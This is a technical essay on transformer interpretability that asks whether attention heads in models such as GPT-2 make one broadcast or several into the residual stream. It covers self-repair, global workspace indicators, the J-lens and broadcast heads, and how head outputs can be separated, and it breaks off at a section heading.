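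Small changes of scale can still matter. Suppose the right token has a logit (its score before the model converts scores into probabilities) of 15, and one head supplies 0.5 of it directly. Removing the head should leave 14.5. But if the removal also shrinks the vector so that the rescaling enlarges everything else by 2%, the result is $14.5 \times 1.02 = 14.79$, which recovers more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024) observed this effect in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They roughly estimated that rescaling alone made up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution to the right token, averaged over many layers. They treat the figure as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement.

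### What the rest of the model does when a head is missing

Rescaling is one cause of self-repair, in which later components partly compensate when researchers remove an earlier one. If those later components respond to a shortfall in the total, regardless of which component caused it, that would be a third reason to think they receive the total.

McGrath and colleagues studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 factual prompts. They removed one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output for a different prompt. In their examples, removing an earlier layer made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the right answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top prediction's logit, also lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Developers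 had trained the model without dropout, which randomly switches parts off, so dropout had not taught it to compensate. The paper did not establish what the compensating heads respond to in the residual stream.

Rushing and Nanda removed single heads, a finer intervention than removing whole layers, and found that self-repair still occurred on ordinary text, though it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. They suggested that the stream holds a draft of the final answer, which many components adjust to reduce its remaining error. This would fit the one-broadcast view well, because the components would all read and correct the same draft.

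One of Rushing and Nanda's experiments comes close to a direct test of anonymity. They took the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium, multiplied it by three and added it to the vector the same head was about to read. The head then contributed less to the right token, so it evidently responds to what is already in the vector, even when that is a copy of its own output. But they also mention that some heads, such as induction heads and previous-token heads, do not seem to be subject to self-repair, which doesn't fit the idea of a shared draft.

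Ahmad and colleagues have since offered a better account of what the compensating components respond to. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters true and false statements to judge, and found one or two MLP neurons in each model that carried just over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, they varied their signal by degrees. A setting of $\lambda = 1$ is the normal signal, 0 is no difference between true and false, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. Within that range, the contribution of a later component $r$ to the verdict followed a straight line:

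$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component works against the core signal. For example, if $\mathrm{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1$, the component contributes $1 - 1 = 0$ in the intact model and looks idle. If the core signal is deleted, it contributes 1. The component follows the same rule in both cases, even though it appears to start compensating for the deletion.

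Of the 81 later components tested (mostly single neurons, or single directions that a head writes), 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three settings also predicted intermediate settings quite well. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads the researchers could test followed the rule, all with negative slopes. The main experiment covers only one task, and the researchers allow that other settings may contain components that really switch on when something is missing.

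A component that follows this rule only has to respond to how much of a signal is present along certain directions, so it doesn't need information about which head or neuron is missing. Where two neurons shared the core's job, changing both affected later components more than changing either one alone, as expected if later components read a combined amount.

But "the total" could mean the whole vector or the sum along the particular directions that a component reads. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) separate the two with an experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They looked for backup heads that compensate when a particular set of three heads is removed. For comparison, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the real set in depth, in the damage their removal caused and in how far it shifted the model's output. Removing those sets did not make the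 backup heads compensate. So the backups respond to the loss of particular content, rather than to any disturbance of the model or to its severity.

Rescaling does not explain these cases either. When Gong and colleagues froze the normalisation, the known backup heads kept about 80% of their increased contribution and became easier to distinguish from other heads. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response in their task to rescaling. This is far less than the earlier 30% would suggest, though the two figures come from different tasks and measure different things.

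Copy suppression doesn't explain all self-repair either. When McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers in GPT-2 small, the release of the two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Backup heads accounted for much of the rest, and they hardly depended on the direction that raises the predicted name's score. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found a similar division in the larger GPT-2 XL, where components other than the suppressing heads accounted for 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair after ten heads were removed. It also reports compensation in a smaller model when the heads were still running but their weights were stored at very low precision, which makes it harder to dismiss self-repair as an artefact of removing heads.

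Self-repair therefore supports a claim weaker than the one-broadcast view. Later components respond to sums, but each seems to respond along its own directions, and different components may well be responding to different sums in the same vector.

### Could the stream's one vector be a workspace?

The summed view would be much stronger if the residual stream counted as a global workspace, because on most versions of global workspace theory a workspace broadcasts one thing at a time. The usual checklist comes from *Consciousness in AI*, a 2023 report by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues that turns theories of consciousness into "indicator properties" for AI systems. Schiavo, in *Mental (State) Breakdown*, summarises its four workspace indicators. The system should have specialised modules that can work in parallel. It should also have a workspace of limited capacity, with a bottleneck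 and a mechanism that selects what gets in. The workspace's contents should be available to all the modules. Attention should depend on the system's current state, so that the system can use the workspace to query one module after another to carry out a complex task.

A reader commenting on Schiavo's post tries treating attention heads as the modules and the residual stream as the workspace, and concludes that the analogy isn't great. The heads don't compete for access to the stream, because the layer adds all their outputs to it.

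The capacity condition, which requires a workspace smaller than the combined capacity of its modules, also gives a mixed result. In GPT-2 small, the combined output of one layer's heads is as wide as the vector, so a single layer has no bottleneck. There is a bottleneck only if we count the heads of all the layers together. Even then, limited room doesn't mean that some heads are selected over others, because every head's output is added to the vector.

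As for availability, every later component can read the vector, but Schiavo describes the third indicator as requiring information to flow back into the modules. Within a single pass, nothing flows back to the heads that wrote the vector.

The strongest objection to counting one broadcast is that summing the heads' outputs doesn't select among them. In Baars's theory, as Newman describes it, a coalition of processors can send a single global message because it has beaten its rivals and shut them out. This isn't a precedent for twelve heads making one broadcast, because adding their outputs includes the rivals and so cannot produce the same kind of unity. Heads 10.0 and 10.7, for example, pull in opposite directions, yet both of their outputs enter the vector.

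### Many stations in one ether

Defenders of several broadcasts can reply with a wireless version of the cable television comparison. A city's radio stations all transmit through the same space, and every receiver in the same spot gets the same sum of their signals, but the city still has more than one radio programme.

I think this reply defeats the simple form of the argument. Radio stations share a medium, and every receiver starts from the combined signal, yet the stations send separate broadcasts. So the heads could also send separate messages, even though they share a vector and every later component starts from the whole of it. The missing labels don't rule this out, since a receiver can pick out a programme by its frequency without a label naming the transmitter.

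Part of the case still holds, however. Radio stations can share the air because regulators assign them different frequencies, but nobody assigns directions to attention heads. If two heads write along a direction that a component reads, that component gets only the total, like a listener tuned to a frequency that two stations are using. The point about shared rescaling also holds, because a head that writes only along its own directions can still weaken every other signal in the vector.

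The radio comparison also doesn't support counting one broadcast per head. Broadcasters sometimes run several synchronised transmitters on one frequency, all carrying the same programme, and listeners hear one station. Similarly, when heads 9.6 and 9.9 both write "Mary" at the last word of the sentence, the final prediction step receives a single, stronger "Mary" signal.

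## The case that the head is the wrong unit

According to the third answer to the counting question, a transformer broadcasts contents, and its heads only help to carry them. It would then be unsurprising for two heads to carry a single "Mary" signal, and we couldn't find the number of broadcasts by counting heads.

### Merging and splitting heads

Suppose two heads have the same attention pattern $A$ on some input. Let $x$ be the matrix whose rows are the residual stream vectors at each position, and let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the two heads' OV circuits. Their joint output is

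$$A x W_1 + A x W_2 = A x\,(W_1 + W_2)$$

The right-hand side is the output of a single head whose OV circuit is $W_1 + W_2$. In GPT-2 small, this merged circuit can write in up to 128 independent directions, twice as many as one head can. Replacing the two heads with this wider head doesn't change what any later component computes. The grouped-query example was a special case in which the two heads also shared a value matrix, so they gathered the same vector $z$.

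The equation also lets us split a head into smaller ones. Merullo and colleagues split a head's OV circuit into 64 pieces. If we give each piece its own copy of the head's attention pattern, one head becomes 64 very narrow heads with the same total output. A layer of GPT-2 small could therefore have 768 heads instead of twelve without changing the model's predictions.

Some heads are redundant even though their patterns differ. If head 3's pattern is the average of the patterns of heads 1 and 2, then

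$$A_3 x W_3 = A_1 x\,\tfrac{W_3}{2} + A_2 x\,\tfrac{W_3}{2}$$

and wider versions of heads 1 and 2 could do the work of all three.

However, heads whose patterns are not mixtures of one another cannot generally be merged, which is why transformers have several heads. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, explains that several heads let a model attend to different kinds of information at different positions, whereas a single head would average them. Its model had eight heads of 64 dimensions, which together used about as much computation as one full-width head. Everything that passes through one head has to share its attention pattern, so the pattern is a real constraint.

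The algebra shows only that what a layer computes does not determine how many heads it has, and two trained heads will probably never have identical attention patterns on every input. Researchers still find the merged form useful. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) sorts the 16 heads of a small transformer into groups and adds up the OV circuits within each group. The model's inputs had separate embeddings for syntax, variable, operation and value. To find which kind each group copied, the paper measures how much the group's summed matrix stretches each kind. Heads 4 and 8, for example, formed one group in the analysis of how the model copies a variable's identity. The sum describes a group's output exactly only where the group's heads have the same attention pattern.

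### Transformers trained on known contents

Nobody has a list of what the heads in an ordinary language model should carry. If a head looks uninterpretable, it might be doing several jobs or part of one, or the researcher might have divided the model up badly. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* avoids this problem by training transformers on artificial sequences, each generated jointly by several independent hidden processes called factors. To predict the next item, the model has to keep updating its estimate of each factor's state, and the researchers can calculate what each update should be.

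The residual stream stores these estimates separately. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) compares two ways a model could store them, either as a joint representation of every combination of states or in a separate subspace for each factor. The joint representation grows much faster as factors are added. Five factors with three states each have $3^5 = 243$ combinations, so a joint probability distribution has 242 free numbers, while five separate distributions have two each, or ten in total. When the factors were independent given the context, the trained models used separate, orthogonal subspaces, even in residual streams of up to 480 dimensions that had room for the joint representation. The paper also reports that when the factors were not truly independent, models still tended to use separate subspaces early in training, although this made them somewhat less accurate.

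So far this supports the case for several broadcasts, with separate contents in separate directions of one vector. But *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* found that each factor need not have its own head. The task constrains only the heads' total contribution to each factor's subspace. Within that limit, some heads specialised in one factor, some contributed jointly to one factor, and some contributed to several. The outcome depended on the statistics of the hidden processes, the number of heads available and the course of training.

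A small example shows how this freedom arises. Suppose that head $h$ multiplies factor $f$'s content by $c_{h,f}$ as it copies it. Across all heads, the content of factor $f$ at position $j$ then arrives at position $i$ with the weight

$$E_f(i,j) = \sum_h c_{h,f}\, A_h(i,j)$$

This is a simplified form of what the study calls effective subspace attention, a quantity that combines attention patterns with OV circuits. Say that factor 1 needs weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two earlier positions, while factor 2 needs 0.3 and 0.7. Two heads can supply these weights in at least two ways:

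| Arrangement | Head 1's attention | What head 1 copies | Head 2's attention | What head 2 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 0.7, 0.3 | all of factor 1 | 0.3, 0.7 | all of factor 2 |
| Shared | 1, 0 | 0.7 of factor 1, 0.3 of factor 2 | 0, 1 | 0.3 of factor 1, 0.7 of factor 2 |

Both arrangements deliver the same weights, so later components receive the same vector. In the specialised arrangement each head's output is a complete update for one factor, whereas in the shared arrangement the two complete updates appear only in the sum of the heads' outputs. A researcher who looked only at the attention patterns would see two heads that each attend to one position, and would have no reason to suspect two factors.

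I think this is the best evidence against counting heads. The case for several broadcasts claimed that one vector can hold several separate contents and that each head supplies its own. Here one vector does hold several contents, but the heads don't always supply them separately. However, the finding comes from artificial data, and it shows only that heads need not each supply their own content. Many heads in the GPT-2 circuit that Wang and colleagues studied had recognisable jobs, and the same may be true of many heads elsewhere.

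### Heads that share a job, and heads with several

Language models trained on real text show some of the same mixing. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks a model's weights into subcomponents, which are patterns in the weights that can span several heads. The subcomponents for attention layers were interpretable and usually spanned more than one head. The paper examined behaviours mainly in a single attention layer, including attending to the previous token, which researchers often attribute to individual "previous-token heads".

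*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* gives a reason why sharing between heads might be necessary, and not just an accident of training. A head copies the same thing from a given token regardless of what the other tokens are. If the right output depends on a combination of earlier tokens, one head copying from one of them may not be able to produce it. In the post, a one-layer model with two heads learns to solve a problem of this kind perfectly through interference between the heads' outputs.

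The trick relies on attention working a bit like an if-else rule, where a head attends to one token if it is present and otherwise to another. In a minimal example, simpler than the model in the post, the output should be +1 if the context contains token A or token B alone, and −1 if it contains both. Head 1 attends to A if it is present and otherwise to B, and head 2 does the reverse. Head 1 writes −0.5 when it attends to A and 1.5 when it attends to B. Head 2 writes 1.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

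| Context | Head 1 writes | Head 2 writes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| B alone | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

Head 1 writes −0.5 both when the answer is +1 and when it is −1, so the answer can be read only from the sum of the heads' outputs, and head 1's output is not a message with its own meaning.

Not every case of interference goes this far. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes an earlier toy model in which the second head cancels the first head's contribution whenever the first has responded to the wrong token. The researchers who built that model thought each head still had a clear task, so they saw the pair as two simple parts combining into something more complex rather than one feature distributed over two heads.

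Single heads also mix computations. *Beyond Components* applies singular value decomposition to heads and MLPs and reports independent computations within single components, on tasks that include the name-completion task from the GPT-2 circuit. The right units may therefore be smaller than a head in some places and larger in others. But one method yields singular directions and another yields patterns across a layer's weights, and neither shows which of its units would count as a broadcast.

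### A shared format

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic start from the content instead. They propose that the model has "a broadcast format that many circuits read from and write to", which they call the J-space. If three heads each add a little "spider" to the vector at the same position, the J-space holds one "spider" there, regardless of which heads supplied it.

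They find the format with a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Take the residual stream vector $h_{\ell,t}$ after layer $\ell$ at position $t$, and change it very slightly. The final-layer vectors at $t$ and at later positions $t'$ then change slightly as well. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change, showing how much each entry of the final vector moves per unit of change in each entry of the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and over a thousand prompts:

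$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

They then multiplied $J_\ell$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns a final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. (Vectors are columns in this formula but rows in the earlier ones.) Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the J-lens vector for one token, the direction that, averaged over many contexts, makes the model more disposed to say that token now or later.

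Because the lens averages effects across contexts, it keeps directions with a consistent link to a word and drops those whose effect varies in ways that cancel out across contexts. Suppose a nudge along one direction raises the score for "spider" by 2 in one context, 1 in a second and 3 in a third. The average effect is 2, so the lens keeps that direction. A nudge along another direction might raise the score by 6 in one context and lower it by 6 in another. Its average effect is zero, so the lens drops it, even though it strongly affects the score in each context.

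The J-space is the set of points that we can reach by adding positive multiples of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. It is not a linear subspace. For example, if the J-lens vectors are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and we can use only one at a time, the J-space is three rays from the origin. A subspace contains the sum of any two of its points and the negative of each, but neither $(1,0) + (0,1) = (1,1)$ nor $(-1,0)$ lies on any of the rays. In a real model, each choice of 25 vectors gives a 25-dimensional cone, and the J-space is the union of these cones. The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors may span the whole stream, just as the three vectors span the plane. The only subspace containing all of them would then be the whole stream.

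The J-space differs in kind from the channels in the GPT-2 circuit. A vector belongs to the J-space if it is a sum of a few word-like vectors with positive coefficients, however many heads contributed to it. Because the J-space isn't a subspace, we cannot find it by looking for heads whose write subspace matches it.

These vectors also affect what the model does. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although that word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They exchanged the vector's "spider" component for an "ant" component and left everything at right angles to those two directions unchanged. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, such swaps made the new answer the model's top answer 70% of the time.

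### Do MLPs amplify J-space content?

If the J-space is a broadcast format, other components should respond to it more strongly than to arbitrary directions. For the MLPs, Gurnee and colleagues took a direction $v$ of length 1, fed it alone to the next layer's MLP, and compared the size of the output with the typical size for random directions $r$:

$$\mathrm{gain}(v) = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell+1}(v) \rVert}{\mathrm{median}_r\, \lVert \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell+1}(r) \rVert}$$

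In roughly the first third of the model, J-lens vectors had a gain of about 1, no higher than for random directions. The gain rose to about 10 in the middle layers and fell again near the output. The directions that single MLP neurons write to had a gain of about 1 throughout, so the MLPs do not amplify every direction the model uses.

Gurnee and colleagues accept that the measure is approximate, because it feeds in a direction without the rest of the vector's usual contents. A large gain also shows that one MLP responds strongly, but it doesn't show that many processes use the content.

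Butlin, Shiller and colleagues at the research organisation Eleos AI raise a more serious problem in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which collects replies to the paper from outside researchers invited by Anthropic. The lens selects directions by their effect on the model's later output, so we should expect them to have unusually large effects inside the model as well. The J-lens vectors could then each be influential for a different reason, without belonging to one shared format.

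A second test by Gurnee and colleagues only partly answers this. They used features from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The features most closely aligned with the J-space had the highest gain, while the gain of the least aligned half stayed near 1. Training the autoencoder did not involve the lens, but the researchers used the lens to sort its features into groups, so the selection effect that Butlin and colleagues describe could reappear.

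### A few heads that relay the format

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for heads that specialise in moving J-space content between positions, and scored each head's OV circuit in two ways.

The first score is again a gain. It compares the average size of the head's output for J-lens vectors with that for random directions. The second, label preservation, tests whether a vector is still recognisable after passing through the head. If the head's output for the "spider" vector is closer to "spider" than to any other J-lens vector, the head scores 1 for that word. It scores 1/2 if "spider" is the second-closest match, 1/3 if it is the third-closest, and so on. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these scores and compared the average with the result for random directions, so a head that copies everything equally well scores zero.

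They ranked the heads of the middle layers on both scores, kept the worse of each head's two ranks, and called the top 1% "broadcast heads". For comparison, they ran the same search for five other sets of directions, including the J-lens vectors all rotated together, which preserves the angles between them but changes where they point in the stream. The heads selected for the real J-lens vectors differed clearly on both scores from those selected for every other set.

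Gurnee and colleagues then set the broadcast heads' outputs to zero at every position and, as a control, did the same to equally large random sets of heads from the same layers. They measured how many of the 25 top-ranked lens tokens at each position were still in the top 25 afterwards. At the most affected layers, 67% remained after removing the broadcast heads and 86% after removing random heads. Some of the effect therefore comes from removing any heads at all, but removing the broadcast heads displaced more than twice as many tokens. The model's top next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions, against 2% for the control.

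The effect was much larger on a task that depends on carrying a concept from one position to another. The researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, added a J-lens vector such as "lightning" at the positions of the user's message, and asked what it detected. The model named the planted concept at a rate of 0.54 with all heads running. Removing the broadcast heads lowered the rate to 0.09, while removing random heads did not lower it.

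This result seems to count against the claim that heads are the wrong unit, because a small set of heads does a large share of the relaying. If 1% of heads do the broadcasting, perhaps we should count only those heads.

I don't think we can count broadcasts by counting heads. A head scores well on label preservation if it copies many different J-lens vectors faithfully, so a good broadcast head can carry "spider" on one occasion and "lightning" on another. The researchers also removed the heads as a group, which cannot show that any one of them has its own message. Even at the most affected layers, two-thirds of the top lens tokens survived the removal, so much of the J-space's content at a position does not depend on these heads.

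The method also scores heads one at a time, so it would miss a relay that several heads perform jointly, like the shared arrangement in which two heads can serve two factors. The 1% may be the heads that relay J-space content on their own, and other heads may relay it jointly.

Butlin and colleagues find the evidence from these heads "inconclusive at present". Because the scores are averages over many J-lens vectors, a head could score well by copying only one part of the J-space, or by copying all of it with some loss. They would be more convinced by heads that copy the J-space more completely and faithfully. Finding that different heads serve different parts would weaken the case for one shared format, because each part might then be a separate channel.

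### What the J-space leaves out

J-lens vectors exist only for single tokens, and many concepts have no single-token name. In the lens, "prompt injection" (a hidden instruction planted in text that a model reads) appears as "prompt" and "injection", and a human has to put the two together. Some concepts also have several tokens. Butlin and colleagues point out that a vocabulary may contain "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" separately, although a useful workspace might need only one representation of a dog. This weakens the case for counting J-lens vectors. The count is partly an artefact of design, because engineers choose a model's vocabulary just as they choose its number of heads.

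Gurnee and colleagues regard the lens as an approximation to whatever format the model uses, and one of their results supports this. In the early middle layers, the autoencoder features closest to the J-space had an even higher gain than the J-lens vectors themselves. The format may therefore consist of directions that the lens only roughly identifies.

The J-space also accounts for no more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. If it contains everything that the model broadcasts, most of what the heads write is not broadcast. A small share of the variance can still have a large effect on behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for whole concepts into a part inside the J-space, which held about 6 or 7% of the variance, and the remainder. They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and swapped one concept for another using only one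 of the parts, with the parts scaled to equal size. Swapping the J-space part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

The remainder still affects much of what the model does. When the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model said the passage was in French, but when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The components that choose the next word must therefore also have received information about the language in some other form. Whether we should call that a second broadcast of the same content or private communication between particular circuits depends on how many kinds of component use it.

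Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, has the most direct independent evidence. In his contribution to the collection, he reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weights model. He is persuaded that models have a shared working memory for intermediate steps and that the J-lens gives useful access to it. But he isn't convinced of all the finer claims about the memory's structure, and he singles out the part of the paper that contains the gain and broadcast-head tests. He suspects that some of those results have other explanations or would not carry over to other models.

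Nanda also explains why a model might develop a shared format. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" before it needs that fact for anything in the text. Many later circuits could use the fact, and many other names could supply it, so with one consistent direction for "basketball", each pair of circuits doesn't need its own. He adds that this reasoning doesn't apply when a circuit reads a concept only if one particular other circuit has produced it. Those two circuits may not use the shared direction at all.

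The inhibition signal in GPT-2 small looks like a narrow use of this kind. It mainly carries a position, which has no obvious one-word name, so the J-lens would probably miss it, though nobody seems to have checked. A count of J-space contents would then leave out a signal that the model's answer depends on. That would be a mistake only if a signal with so few kinds of reader counts as a broadcast.

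## Can later components separate what the heads added together?

Whatever we count, a number above one only makes sense if later components can tell the items apart, and those components receive only a sum. We can't recover 2 and 3 from 5 alone, but adding vectors sometimes loses no information, depending mostly on the number of dimensions.

### One layer on its own

In GPT-2 small, the joined results of a layer's twelve heads are as wide as the stream, so the output matrix $W_O$ is square. Call the layer's total attention output $y$:

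$$y = [z_1, \ldots, z_{12}]\,W_O$$

Suppose that $W_O$ is invertible, as almost every square matrix is. Then

$$[z_1, \ldots, z_{12}] = y\,W_O^{-1}$$

$W_O^{-1}$ splits into twelve blocks of 64 columns, $M_1$ to $M_{12}$. Head $h$ gathered $z_h = y M_h$ and wrote $y M_h W_O^h$, where $y$ is the sum of what all the heads wrote. This sum determines every head's contribution exactly, so adding the heads together loses no information.

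The heads do not have to write at right angles to one another for this to work. Take two heads that gather one number each and a stream with two dimensions. Let head 1 write along $(1, 1)$ and head 2 along $(1, 2)$, only about 18 degrees apart. If they gather 2 and 3, the total is

$$2\,(1,1) + 3\,(1,2) = (5, 8)$$

Twice the first coordinate minus the second gives $10 - 8 = 2$, head 1's number. The second coordinate minus the first gives $8 - 5 = 3$, head 2's number. Each rule cancels the other head's contribution, and the coefficients of the two rules are the columns of $W_O^{-1}$.

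The block $M_h$ has 768 rows and 64 columns, the same shape as a head's value matrix. If a later head could read only $y$, and its value matrix happened to equal $M_h$, it would copy everything head $h$ gathered and nothing from the other eleven heads.

This also removes one of the arguments for a single broadcast, in which head 1 added a vector $v$ and head 2 subtracted it without any later component noticing. Both heads can write $v$ only if it lies in both write subspaces. If $v = a W_O^1 = b W_O^2$, then

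$$[a, -b, 0, \ldots, 0]\,W_O = 0$$

and invertibility forces $a$ and $b$ to be zero. In such a layer, no two heads can make a hidden exchange of this kind.

### Models with more head dimensions than stream dimensions

The proof requires the heads' dimensions to add up to no more than the stream's dimension. In many models the two are equal, because designers set each head's dimension to the stream's dimension divided by the number of heads. Llama-70B also meets the condition. Its heads share value matrices, but this doesn't affect the proof, which uses only the output matrix.

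Some current models are far outside it. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two open-weight models whose heads are unusually large:

| Model | Heads × dimensions per head | Total | Width of the layer's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 × 64 | 768 | 768 |
| Llama-70B | 64 × 128 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64 × 512 | 32,768 | 4,096 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 128 × 512 | 65,536 | 7,168 |

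In the Flash model, the attention layer reduces the heads' results from 32,768 numbers to 4,096, so there are at least $32{,}768 - 4{,}096 = 28{,}672$ independent ways to change what the heads gathered without changing the total. The layer has 64 heads, and eight would be enough to fill the output if their write subspaces didn't overlap.

The model also compresses the results in two stages to save computation. It first divides the 64 heads into eight groups and reduces each group's 4,096 numbers to 1,024. It then maps the resulting 8,192 numbers to the final 4,096. Information about individual heads can be lost in the first stage, and information about whole groups can be lost in the second.

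The loss may matter less than these figures suggest. All the heads in a DeepSeek-V4 attention layer read from one shared set of stored entries, each serving as both key and value, so the 32,768 numbers they gather are far from unrelated. But separation is no longer guaranteed, and the hidden exchange between two heads is possible again.

### The rest of the vector

Even in GPT-2 small, later components never receive $y$ alone. They receive $x + y$, where $x$ is whatever the vector held before. A later head that applies $M_h$ gets

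$$(x + y)\,M_h = z_h + x M_h$$

In the two-head example, suppose the vector already held $(1, 0)$ before the heads added their outputs. It then holds $(6, 8)$ afterward, and the rules that gave 2 and 3 now give $12 - 8 = 4$ and $8 - 6 = 2$. Both answers are wrong, and a later component cannot detect the error from $(6, 8)$ alone.

An invertible $W_O$ makes this overlap unavoidable because its rows span the whole stream. For any earlier content $x$, some set of head results would have produced exactly the same vector. Invertibility keeps the heads separable from one another, but it also means that the rest of the model writes to the same directions they do.

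With more layers, the heads' outputs soon have more dimensions in total than the residual stream. GPT-2 small's 144 heads have 9,216 output dimensions between them, while the stream has 768. At least $9{,}216 - 768 = 8{,}448$ independent changes to the heads' outputs therefore leave their sum the same, so the sum cannot determine what each head wrote.

A reader with fixed weights runs out of dimensions even sooner. To ignore eleven heads of one layer, it must ignore $11 \times 64 = 704$ dimensions, which leaves 64 for the remaining head. If it must also ignore one head from another layer with a separate write subspace, no dimensions remain. So unless the weights are specially arranged, no later head can copy everything from one earlier head while ignoring all the other heads of just two layers.

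But a later component rarely needs all 64 numbers from a head. The channels that Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 small were one- or two-dimensional. If each of the 144 heads wrote along only two directions, they would need 288 dimensions, and later components could separate all of them exactly with fixed linear maps. This overestimates how well they can be separated, because heads also write along other directions and the MLPs write too. Still, it shows that separation depends more on how few dimensions each head's content occupies than on the number of heads.

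### How much overlap to expect by chance

Separation doesn't have to be exact to be useful, so we also need to know how much unwanted content a reader picks up. Suppose one head writes a vector of length 1 in a random direction, and a reader takes in everything in some other head's 64-dimensional write subspace. Let $P$ be the matrix that projects onto that subspace. The squared length the reader picks up by accident is, on average,

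$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,u P u^\top\big] = \frac{\mathrm{trace}(P)}{768} = \frac{64}{768} \approx 8.3\%$$

On average, 1/768 of a random unit vector $u$'s squared length lies along each of the 64 mutually perpendicular directions that span the subspace, so 1/12 lies in the subspace as a whole. The average is the same when $u$ comes from another random 64-dimensional subspace.

The 8.3% overlap is a fraction of squared length, so the unwanted part of another head's vector has a typical length of $\sqrt{1/12} \approx 0.29$, or 29% of the original vector. If all 144 heads wrote vectors of length 1 in unrelated directions, the expected squared length of the interference in one head's subspace from the other 143 would be $143/12 \approx 11.9$. A later component that reads that whole subspace would then receive interference about three and a half times as long as the head's own vector.

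A reader that takes in only one direction does much better:

| Other vectors of length 1 | Interference when reading 64 directions | Interference when reading one direction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.29 | 0.16 |
| 143 | 3.45 | 0.43 |

The figures are typical lengths, relative to a wanted signal of length 1. With twenty other writers and a single direction, the signal stands out clearly. With all 143, it is still larger than the interference, but a reader would often badly misread its strength. The estimate also leaves out the MLPs and assumes that every vector has the same length.

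### What sparse activity makes possible

Superposition relies on only a few contents being active at a time. This helps separation in two different ways, which need quite different machinery.

Suppose three contents are represented in a plane by the directions $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0, 1)$ and $c = (0.6, 0.8)$. The vector $(3, 4)$ could then be either $5c$ or $3a + 4b$, and because there are more contents than dimensions, the vector alone doesn't determine which. Knowing that activity is sparse can resolve the ambiguity. If only one content is ever active at a time, the vector must be $5c$.

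The same reasoning works in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. For almost any list of directions, however long, every set of 768 of them is linearly independent. If two different combinations, each of at most 384 directions, gave the same vector, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 768 directions that adds up to zero, which independence rules out. So the vector determines which directions were added and in what amounts, as long as there were no more than 384 of them.

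The limit is much tighter for whole heads. If the write subspaces are in general position, any twelve of them are independent, and the vector determines which heads wrote what as long as no more than six of the 144 are active. But each head's attention weights in GPT-2 sum to 1, so it nearly always copies at least a little. *DeepSeek-V4* adds a learned term to the softmax's denominator that lets a head's total attention fall almost to zero. This would make sparse activity across heads easier, but that model's heads overlap far more than GPT-2's.

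This kind of recovery is possible in principle, but it requires searching the possible combinations for the sparse one that fits. A later head or neuron instead multiplies the vector by fixed weights. In the plane, a linear readout that gives 1 for $a$ and ignores $b$ has to read only the first coordinate, so it also gives 0.6 for every unit of $c$. When the vector is $5c$, it gives 3, the same output as for $3a$, although $a$ is absent.

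A fixed reader can do better if a nonlinear step follows the reading. An MLP neuron passes on roughly the part of its reading that exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, one unit of $a$ gets through at reduced strength, and one unit of $c$ does not. This fails if $c$ is strong enough, because 5 units of it give a reading of 3. Thresholding works when few contents are active, their directions are nearly perpendicular and none of them is much stronger than the rest. The softmax in an attention head can do something similar for content that enters its queries or keys, since small errors in the scores hardly matter when one position scores far higher than the others.

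Content that a head copies through its values has no such protection, because copying is linear for a given attention pattern and any interference is copied to the destination position too. A later MLP may remove the interference there, but it is still more important for copied content to use directions that other heads don't write to.

### What trained models do with their dimensions

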